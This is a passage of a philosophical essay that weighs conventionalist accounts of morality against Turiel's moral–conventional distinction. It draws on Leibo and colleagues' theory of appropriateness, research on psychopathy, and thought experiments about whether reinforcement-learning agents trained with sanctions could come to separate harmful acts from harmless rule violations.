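The language models that Liga and colleagues studied judged cruelty and bad manners in largely the same way, and conventionalists hold that people do too. On their view, all norms, including moral ones, are patterns of behavior that a group learns and enforces with sanctions. A rule against hitting and a dress code are therefore the same kind of thing, and people have merely learned to treat them differently. Conventionalists have to explain how a four-year-old comes to think that a teacher can cancel the dress code but not the rule against hitting.

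### Conventions about what to condemn

The most detailed recent version comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group of AI researchers that includes Raphael Köster, who led the berry experiment. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they try to explain how people know what is appropriate, partly so that developers can build AI systems that behave appropriately.

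Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, they define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the "weight of precedent". People answer the phone with "hello" because others do, and another word would have worked as well. Unlike Lewis's definition, this one doesn't require common knowledge.

Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. This is broader than a penalty imposed on an offender, because the offender may never hear of the sanction. For example, someone who complains to friends about a president's conduct is sanctioning the president, and the friends learn what a president should not do.

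A norm exists when a convention of sanctioning extends across a whole society, so that it covers strangers too. The sanctioned behaviour need not itself be conventional. People may praise skilled woodworking, for example, but carpenters also work as they do because furniture has to stand up. Some conventions are not norms, such as the matching threads of nuts and bolts. Driving on the correct side of the road is both a convention and a norm.

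### What does someone like me do here?

Leibo and colleagues model a person as something like a language model with a memory, which acts by predicting what comes next rather than by maximizing reward. The person answers three questions, taken from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, and the answer to the third is the action: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

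Suppose that Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will most likely eat the apple. If she remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. The same is true if she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, but then she will also tend to avoid apples on other occasions, whereas Bob's request applies only to this one.

The formal definitions work by imagining changes to a person's memory. Let *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*) be the probability that someone with memory *m* does *a* after observing *o*. In the altered memory *m′*, everyone who used to say "hello" said "duck duck duck" instead. With *a* for the old greeting and *a′* for the new one, the person is sensitive to convention if

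$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m) \quad \text{and} \quad p(a \mid o, m') < p(a' \mid o, m')$$

The altered memory makes "hello" less likely than before, and less likely than "duck duck duck". Sensitivity to sanctions works similarly. If a remembered act is now followed by disapproval, the person becomes less likely to perform it. The theory measures a convention's entrenchment by the smallest share of relevant memories that would have to change for the person to reliably do something else.

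These formulas contain no gains or losses. An agent in the orchard learns to avoid theft by being fined, but a person in this theory can learn the same thing from gossip about a thief.

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit from implicit norms. An explicit norm, such as a law or a proverb, has a standard wording, and it guides people when they recall it. An implicit norm has no agreed wording and is built into the network that makes the predictions. For example, Japanese people sit farther apart when they talk than Americans do, and Americans sit farther apart than Venezuelans, but these rules have no standard wording. The two kinds of norm can conflict, as on a road with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour where everyone drives at 75.

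Practice can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. When an explicit norm conflicts with an implicit one and nobody is watching, Leibo and colleagues expect people to follow the implicit norm. They use this to explain what Jonathan Haidt called moral dumbfounding. People who condemned a family for eating its dead dog, for example, might run out of reasons without changing their minds. On their account, these people judged the act wrong because of an implicit norm, though they also endorsed an explicit norm that permits acts that are harmless and fair.

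### Morality and progress

On this theory, moral language is a way of sanctioning. Someone who calls an act moral claims that the community approves of it and that the norm is important and applies widely. To explain the pattern that Turiel found, Leibo and colleagues suggest that people come to see their most deeply absorbed moral norms as unconditional and other norms as depending on what others expect. They treat norms as generally arbitrary but leave open whether norms against harm or inequality are exceptions, since a society might not survive without them.

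Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, develop the political side of the theory. They reject the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they describe moral progress as sewing a quilt from very different patches, held together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, rather than as seeing a truth more clearly. On this view, even the condemnation of war crimes is historically contingent, and people defend it because it helps them live together.

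Leibo and colleagues argue that people generally cannot tell important rules from silly ones, because breaking either draws the same punishment. This claim fits the berry agents better than it fits children, who can see that a shove makes someone cry. The 2025 essay also dismisses Turiel's theory in a footnote, saying that cross-cultural research has effectively rebutted it. That research casts doubt on Turiel's claim about the content of moral judgments, but it doesn't explain why people are less willing to accept an authority's permission for some acts than for others.

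### Philosophers with similar views

Anthropologists have long treated morality as custom. Sackris quotes Ruth Benedict, who wrote in 1934 that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

Heath (2017), in *Morality, convention and conventional morality*, notes that many anthropologists and sociologists regard moral rules as a type of social norm, while moral philosophers have mostly resisted this view. Some philosophers cite Turiel in their defence, but Heath argues that Turiel claims much less than they think, because he classes much of what they call morality as convention or places it in a broad region between morality and convention. Turiel's idea of convention is so narrow that most etiquette falls into this middle region. Heath attributes the problem to a failure to separate genuine conventions from "norms with conventional elements". A rule that mourners must wear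 black might be such a norm, since the colour is arbitrary but the demand for respect may not be.

In *Delineating the Moral Domain*, Edouard Machery (2012) asks whether people everywhere distinguish moral norms from other norms and, if they do, whether this ability evolved or is a cultural invention. He has since argued that the distinction is a historical invention. On this view, a society could have a firm rule against murder without classing it as a moral rule.

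Machery designed a questionnaire with Stephen Stich and Joseph Henrich to study whether the category of moral judgment is an invention. It describes 20 judgments, such as the view of many Americans that fair-skinned people should use sunscreen on the beach. Participants say whether they agree, and then whether they consider their own answer a moral judgment or some other kind. If the category is an invention, some societies should sort the judgments very differently or have no consistent way to sort them.

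Sackris goes furthest and denies that people draw any meaningful distinction between moral and conventional violations. He argues that if they did, moral judgments should involve distinctive brain activity, but that the evidence suggests these judgments come from general abilities. The only brain study he knows of that directly compared the two kinds of violation found that judging them uses largely the same brain areas.

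Sackris's argument is weak because it assumes that a meaningful distinction must show up as a difference between brain areas. A referee presumably uses the same general abilities to apply the rules of football and rugby, but still knows which game allows players to pick up the ball. Sackris anticipates this reply and relies instead on surveys in which the features Turiel attributes to moral judgments don't always occur together. A conventionalist doesn't need Sackris's conclusion, and can accept that people draw the moral–conventional distinction as long as they learned it from their group.

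### The argument in four steps

These authors differ, and none of them states the whole case in one place, but it can be put as follows.

1. People learn which acts are wrong from what others do and condemn.
2. What a group condemns depends on precedent, and the group could have condemned something else.
3. To call an act morally wrong is to express or reinforce the group's condemnation.
4. Whatever makes moral rules seem special is also learned from the group.

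If all four claims are true, moral norms are learned conventions of sanctioning. Each of them faces a serious objection.

### Could children learn it so early?

The philosopher Richard Joyce doubts that young children could have learned the moral–conventional distinction from experience. A child can observe that some offences provoke more outrage than others, but in his view she can't learn from observation that no authority can excuse these offences, or that some rules are local and others general. Joyce concludes that part of the ability must be innate. Sackris accepts the argument but concludes instead that people don't have a consistent distinction to explain.

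Joyce underestimates how much a child can observe. Suppose that she has spent time in five places, including her home, her nursery and her grandparents' house. All five forbade hitting, and only one forbade pajamas. She could estimate the chance that a sixth place forbids an act by counting, as the members of the group did in the legibility model. If she starts with one imaginary case on each side, she gets

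$$\frac{5+1}{5+2} \approx 86\% \text{ for hitting} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1+1}{5+2} \approx 29\% \text{ for pajamas}$$

She has learned that one rule is more general than the other without any concept of harm.

Authority independence is harder to learn this way. The child may have seen a school lift its dress code for a day, but she has probably never seen a teacher permit hitting, so she cannot know from experience what would happen if one did. She may have to rely on how adults talk. Sackris points out that adults present both "Do not hit" and "Do not touch the stove" as absolute rules. If children learn authority independence from this kind of teaching, they should also think the stove rule holds even when an adult lifts it.

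This reply works less well for unfamiliar acts. In the marble experiment, five-year-olds told an adult when a puppet caused a loss in a way that adults had probably not warned them about. A conventionalist can say the children were applying a broader rule they had learned, such as a rule against spoiling things for others. That is possible, but the broader the rule, the closer it comes to a general concern about harm.

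### Rules that most societies share

Most groups seem to prohibit unprovoked violence, at least against their own members, while their greetings and funeral colours vary far more. This is puzzling if groups could condemn almost anything.

One reply is that unconnected societies may arrive at the same rule because it solves the same problem, much as they might all invent the bowl. Leibo and colleagues add that the shared rules are often narrower than they seem, since members of a group may consider it immoral to steal from one another but acceptable to steal from outsiders. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can also sustain rules that do no good, so a rule's survival doesn't prove that it is useful.

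The reply is plausible, but it changes the theory. If groups keep a rule against assault because they would break up without it, then another rule would not have worked as well, and the rule is not a convention in the usual sense. The way people enforce it may still be conventional, since each member may condemn assault because others do. It is therefore too strong to say that every norm is a convention, though every norm may still depend on a convention of sanctioning.

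Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, reject the weaker claim too. They argue that conventions mainly help people coordinate, while norms make people accountable to one another. A convention, unlike a norm, also depends on what people do. Everyone in a town might drop litter and still accept a rule against it. Leibo and colleagues' definition counts that rule as a norm as long as people scold one another for littering. If they stop scolding but still feel that they are doing wrong when they litter, the definition implies that the norm no longer exists, whereas Southwood and Eriksson can say that it remains.

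### The reformer

A woman in a slave-owning society might say that slavery is wrong although everyone around her accepts it. If calling an act wrong means saying that the community disapproves of it, her statement is false. It is also false on Benedict's version, which equates what is good with what is habitual. Yet we can understand her, and many of us think she is right.

Conventionalists can answer that the reformer is trying to change what her community condemns. Leibo and colleagues describe several ways this can succeed. People who privately dislike a norm may abandon it quickly once they see that others dislike it too. A new law can also change attitudes, as researchers found when American states legalized same-sex marriage at different times. But this explains only how reformers win, not what the woman means before anyone agrees with her.

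She may be appealing to another norm that her society already has. A slave-owner who accepts "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you" accepts a rule that counts against slavery, even if custom allows it. She may also have generalized from familiar cases. Her society condemns beating a neighbour, and a beaten slave suffers in the same way, so a mind that completes patterns can extend the condemnation to beating a slave. This is the conventionalist's best reply, because it lets a person reach a judgment that nobody around her has made. But it requires giving up the idea that moral statements report the community's approval.

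The harder question is whether the reformer's society improves if it listens to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the moral–conventional distinction, writers sometimes confuse what makes a judgment moral, rather than prudential or legal, with whether it is correct. A conventionalist can avoid this confusion by answering only the first question. But Leibo and colleagues also offer an account of progress, in which the central question is "How can we live together?" Slave societies have lasted for centuries, so stability alone does not support the reformer. She needs a reason to count the slaves among those who must agree on how to live together, and her society's conventions may not provide one.

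### Causes and grounds

In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood (2011) argues that moral and conventional judgments differ in the role that social practices play in grounding them, not in the form or content of the principles involved. A guest explaining why he should pass the port to the left has to mention that people there pass it that way, but he can explain why he shouldn't hit his host without mentioning any such practice. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, similarly says that rape would be wrong however common it was, while passing the port the wrong way isn't morally wrong even where it breaches a hallowed custom.

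A conventionalist can reply that the cause of a judgment may differ from the reason a person gives for it. Children may learn to say "because it hurts" the same way they learn to say "because it's the rule". On this reply, Southwood correctly describes how people justify their judgments, and people learn both kinds of justification from their group.

Learning something from a group doesn't make it a convention. A child learns from her teacher that seven times eight is fifty-six, but the teacher's approval doesn't make it true. Leibo and colleagues can resist the comparison only because they extend their theory to facts, holding that standards of evidence are as culturally contingent as any other norms. Anyone who finds that hard to accept will want a separate argument that the rule against hitting differs from arithmetic in this respect.

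*The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity* raises a related difficulty about why anyone should obey conventions. It argues that people have collective obligations, for example to see that workers are paid enough, and that following a local custom, such as tipping in America or queuing in England, is a way of doing one's fair share. If this is right, some obligations exist before any convention. A conventionalist can reply that people learned those obligations too, but this only explains why people believe in the obligations. It doesn't show that the obligations depend on the belief.

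### A convention about which rules can change

Leibo and colleagues explain Turiel's findings by proposing that deeply absorbed moral norms come to seem unconditional. This fits some cases well. They cite a bloody conflict in which religious dissenters who made the sign of the cross with two fingers accepted persecution rather than use three. But we cannot tell from this explanation which norms will seem unconditional. People deeply absorb the proper distance for a conversation, yet they can presumably accept that it differs abroad. "Don't hit", on the other hand, is one of the most explicit rules a child hears. Limiting the claim to moral norms does not help, because the difference between moral and other norms is what needs explaining.

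A better explanation is that people also learn rules about changing rules. Leibo and colleagues discuss these for law, using H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern behaviour, and secondary rules, which include rules about who may change the primary ones. A school could have an informal version, in which children learn that a teacher may lift the dress code but nobody may lift the rule against hitting. The children would then distinguish moral from conventional rules as Turiel describes, but that distinction would itself be a convention.

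This explanation predicts that the pattern will vary with local ideas about who can change which rules. The orthodox Hindus in Shweder's study, who treated very few offences as conventional, fit that prediction. So do the children in traditional Arab villages who said that calling a teacher by his first name was wrong whatever an authority said.

Studies of adults' judgments about harm are harder to interpret. Permission excused rough commando training far more often than hair-pulling, perhaps because people have learned that armies may authorize such training. In 2009, Paulo Sousa and colleagues repeated the study and asked participants to explain their answers. About half accepted harming soldiers in training if it was authorized, and 15 to 20 percent treated acts such as whipping or torture as wrong only in some places or only without permission. Those who excused a harm often mentioned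 the victim's consent or the harm's usefulness. Machery replies that people who excuse torture for its usefulness still contradict Turiel, who predicted that they would call it wrong regardless. He is right about that, but the participants' reasons give conventionalism little support, because those reasons concern the victim and the consequences as well as who may lift the rule.

Answers about other countries are also ambiguous. Sackris reports Quintelier and Fessler's point that people may call an act wrong everywhere because they assume that every society has a convention against it. Sackris's own survey with James Beebe found that people treat moral claims as less objective when they consider them controversial, which suggests that perceived agreement affects these judgments. In another study, participants condemned acts in distant times and places when asked for their personal judgment,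 but answered more like conventionalists when asked to judge the acts in the context of those times and places.

Better questions could separate a learned convention about change from a response to harm.

| Test | If people learned which rules can change | If harm itself matters |
|---|---|---|
| A community's leaders may suspend the rule against hitting, but nobody may suspend a harmless food taboo | Children accept permission to hit, but not to break the taboo | Children still resist permission to hit |
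| Children learn an invented game with a harmless rule that nobody may change | They reject permission to break it | They accept permission once they see that nobody is hurt |
| People imagine that nearly every society allows unprovoked hitting | Far fewer call it wrong everywhere | Most still call it wrong everywhere |

The test in the community whose leaders may suspend the rule against hitting would be the most informative, because following the local convention and responding to harm would lead children there to different answers. If they still said that a leader could not excuse hitting, although they had often seen leaders do so without criticism, a learned convention about changing rules could not explain their answers. The results may well fall in between, since people could learn some of the pattern from their group and still respond to harm.

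A conventionalist could explain away any of these results by proposing, after the fact, another convention that the children had learned. Researchers can prevent this by first recording which rules adults lift, who lifts them and how others react, then using these records to predict each child's answers before interviewing the children.

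## What a moral–conventional split among learning agents would show

Children grow up among people who already treat rules against hitting differently from rules about pajamas, so a conventionalist can say that they learned the distinction from adults. Agents that start from random weights and never read human text have no such teachers. Suppose experimenters fined such agents for using either a harmful switch or a harmless one, and that once the fines stopped, every population went back to the harmless switch but kept avoiding the harmful one. This result might seem to show that morality is more than a local custom.

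### From agents to a natural category

If agents came to treat harmful acts as wrong regardless of the rules, without being taught to, one could argue that the best explanation is that social life contains some regularity that sets harmful acts apart, and that learners tend to find it. The moral category would then be natural, in the sense that different learners discover it and no society had to invent it.

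This applies the natural abstraction hypothesis, a more general idea that *Abstractions are not Natural* credits to John Wentworth. According to the hypothesis, the world can be summarised briefly while keeping most of the information relevant for prediction, and many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries. The standard example is a gas, whose large-scale behaviour we can predict from its energy, volume and number of particles without tracking individual molecules.

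*An Ontology of Representations*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, explains Wentworth's mathematical version. A "natural latent" is a hidden variable that meets two conditions. Once we know it, the parts of the system are approximately independent, and we can work it out from any single part. In the orchard, the fact that B has lost apples might come close to meeting both. It explains why B eats less, guards its store and chases A. An observer who knows about the loss learns little more about how B guards its store by watching it eat, and could guess the loss from any of the three behaviours. Agents of many designs may therefore learn to represent harm because it helps them predict what others will do.

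But an agent can represent harm without avoiding it. A thief also benefits from knowing which agents have just lost apples, because they are likely to be on guard. A comment on the essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that people are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, yet have concepts of both. Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true of harm, something else has to explain why agents would treat harmful acts as wrong.

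*Dialogue* is a written debate about whether language models have found a natural category of this kind. The researcher davidad claims that recent models have grasped a natural abstraction of good. His opponent replies that the models give contradictory answers, which depend heavily on the prompt. Even if davidad is right, the models could have learned the category from their training text.

### What the designer put into the world

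The behavior of agents trained without text still depends on their designer's choices. In the earlier example of the two switches, agents that counted 60 percent of one another's losses as their own had reason to avoid the harmful switch after the fines stopped. At 40 percent, pressing it would be worth 0.2 points, and every population should start pressing it again. Agreement among 20 populations would then reflect the designer's single decision about how much weight agents give to one another's losses.

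Even without this concern, the designer has still decided that apples can belong to somebody, that others can see a theft and that victims can respond. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates why such shared conditions matter with sharks and dolphins, which have similar shapes because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. But the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, look quite different. Learners with similar data and pressures may likewise arrive at the same concept, which does not by itself show that the concept reflects the structure of the world. Twenty populations with the same map, rewards and learning algorithm have even more in common than sharks and dolphins do, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

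The essay also warns that agreement with human judgments can be superficial. Standard image classifiers recognize an apple as reliably as people do, but after changes to the picture that people barely notice, they may confidently classify the apple as a toaster. An agent might similarly avoid every harm that the experimenters thought to test and still block a gate so that another agent starves. So a split between two switches would be weak evidence that the agents' category matches ours.

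### Victims who push back

An agent that moved between groups could learn one regularity relevant to the moral–conventional distinction without having a stake in other agents' welfare. It would meet resistance to theft in nearly every group, but to wearing a hat in only some. An agent whose apples are stolen has a reason to resist in any group, whereas nobody has a reason to object to a hat unless the group has a rule about hats.

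Suppose that an agent has lived in ten orchards. Thieves paid a penalty in nine of them, and hat-wearers in two. If the agent starts with one imaginary case on each side, it will put the chance of a penalty in the eleventh orchard at 10/12 for theft and 3/12 for a hat. If each act gains 1 point and a penalty takes away 3, the expected values are

$$1 - 3 \times \tfrac{10}{12} = -1.5 \text{ for theft} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 3 \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 0.25 \text{ for a hat}$$

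The agent should avoid theft and wear a hat from its first day. This matches the answer people give for moral rules when asked Turiel's question about whether a rule holds in other places, although the agent acts only in its own interest.

This would be the most interesting way for agents to develop the split, because the designer would not have had to write concern for others into the reward.

However, such agents would have found the category of acts that victims resist, which is not quite the same as the category of harmful acts. A victim may be too weak to resist, or may never find out who took the apples, and the agent in the example would have no reason to spare such a victim. People who condemn slavery, by contrast, do not think it was less wrong where slaves were unable to fight back.

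### Moral, immoral and non-moral

Doubts about whether Turiel's criteria identify moral judgments in people are more serious for agents. The comparison with gold requires obvious samples to start from, and nobody has one of an agent's moral judgment. Researchers would have to apply the human criteria to agents and hope that they pick out the same thing.

Some philosophers would deny that an agent that passes the test has judged anything to be wrong. On Allan Gibbard's theory, an act is morally wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaun Nichols objected that children do not understand guilt until they are about seven, but pass Turiel's test by four. This objection works only if passing the test shows a capacity for moral judgment. A follower of Gibbard could reject that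 assumption for children, and would have even more reason to reject it for learning agents that press switches.

A judgment can be moral in kind and still be mistaken. The philosopher William Frankena pointed out that "moral" has two opposites. We contrast it with "immoral" when we ask whether a judgment is correct, and with "non-moral" when we ask whether it is a moral judgment rather than, say, a legal or aesthetic one. Turiel's criteria address only the second question. By those criteria, a slave-owner makes a moral judgment if he believes that freeing slaves is wrong in every country, whatever the law says, because it harms their owners.

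The same limit applies to anything that learners tend to discover. If agents in nearly every simulated society also learned to take revenge, we would have as much reason to call revenge a natural category as we have for harm, but that would not settle whether anyone ought to take revenge. A split among agents could count against the claim that the moral–conventional distinction is a local invention, but it could not show that hitting is wrong.

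### If the agents do not split

If agents that learn from sanctions treat harmful and harmless acts alike, this would give a conventionalist weak grounds for arguing that people distinguish them only because their culture taught them to. The agents may lack something that every child has.

| What the agents may lack | Why they might then fail to split |
|---|---|
| Any sign of suffering | A thief sees apples move but nothing that shows what the loss means to their owner |
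| A stake in others | The agents can see distress, but it makes no difference to their own reward |
| A variety of rules | The agents can memorize each rule separately and never need a category |

A reader of *An Ontology of Representations* reports an informal result consistent with the importance of variety. The reader trained the same kind of network on different amounts of text. When the network could memorize the material, it reached 97 percent accuracy in training, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. When there was too much to memorize, accuracy fell to about 43 percent, but the network could sort novels it had never seen into coherent groups. Agents that know only two rules are like the network that could memorize everything.

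Experimenters can add more rules and visible distress without deciding in advance whether agents will distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, but giving agents a large enough stake in others' welfare would largely decide it.

### Offenders who know the rules

Research on psychopathy offers a human parallel. Psychopathic people typically understand society's rules but show no guilt when they break them. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's questions to 10 psychopathic offenders and 10 other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic offenders treated moral and conventional violations alike.

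A common explanation for why Blair's offenders did not distinguish moral from conventional rules is that they lack empathy. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* describes the theory that weak emotional responses keep people with psychopathic traits from learning to avoid acts that distress others, though it notes that the evidence is mixed. If the theory is right, these offenders resemble agents that know only what is punished. Such an agent's failure to make the distinction would reflect its lack of concern for others and would not show that rules against harm are mere conventions.

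The resemblance is imperfect, however. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy 2014), the psychopathic offenders tended to deny that permission could make any of the acts acceptable, whereas agents that obeyed only because of fines would eventually return to both acts once the fines stopped. The offenders may also have wanted to seem reformed, in which case condemning everything was the safest answer.

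Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to limit such strategic answers with a forced-choice format. They tested 109 inmates with varying degrees of psychopathy. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well inmates separated moral from conventional violations, although IQ and some individual facets of psychopathy did. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

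The larger study is the better one, but it does not rule out a weak relation. With 109 people, it had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27, and a smaller chance of detecting a weaker one. Blair's study, with two groups of ten, had the same chance only if the group averages differed by about 1.3 standard deviations. In 2013, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the larger study, reviewed research that used Turiel's task and five other tools. They tentatively concluded that any deficits in psychopathic people's moral judgments seem subtle.

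If people with little concern for others can sort the rules correctly, sorting them does not require concern. The inmates had heard other people talk about right and wrong all their lives. *Beyond Trolleyology* distinguishes between understanding what society considers wrong and having personal standards about what is acceptable. Agents that know only what is punished might acquire something like that understanding without the personal standards. Suppose the orchard's lamp suspends the fines for wearing hats but never the fines for theft. Agents would learn from the fines to wear hats when the lamp is lit and to leave other agents' apples alone. If the lamp suspended both fines, the fines would give them no reason to treat the two acts differently.

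The two readings therefore need different tests. To test whether agents can learn which rules an authority may lift, experimenters should use sanctions that indicate which rules those are. They must sanction both acts in the same way if they want to test whether harm matters to the agents.

### Innate or learned

Some philosophers think that children pass Turiel's test so early because part of morality is innate. Susan Dwyer argued in 1999 that the best explanation for the distinction's universality and early appearance is that children are born with something like a universal moral grammar. She modelled this on Noam Chomsky's account of the innate capacity for language. Richard Joyce also thinks that part of the ability to draw the distinction is innate. Royzman, Leeman and Baron suggested that children are born with something narrower, a "proto-prohibition" against harming people, which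 gives a special status to the rules about harm that they learn from others. Learning accounts instead explain the distinction by what children can work out from a victim's pain, their own emotions or the way adults enforce and explain rules.

Agents that start with random weights have no moral grammar, so a split would show that a learner can draw the distinction without one, though not that children do. A four-year-old who is awake 12 hours a day has lived through about 63 million waking seconds. The berry agents each trained for about a billion steps, all in one small world. That is sixteen times as much experience if a step counts as a second. Success after that much practice would be weak evidence against an argument that relies on how early children draw the distinction.

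The reward function plays part of the role that nativists assign to innate endowment. An agent that loses reward whenever others do has a concern for them that it did not have to learn. If such an agent comes to treat moral and conventional rules differently, the result fits an account on which children are born with concern for others but learn the rules.

Whether the distinction is innate is also a separate question from whether it is natural in Wentworth's sense. Another comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that human ideas of good suit intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share them. An innate category could thus be peculiar to our species. Children, by contrast, have to learn arithmetic, yet the essay predicts that aliens would discover it too.
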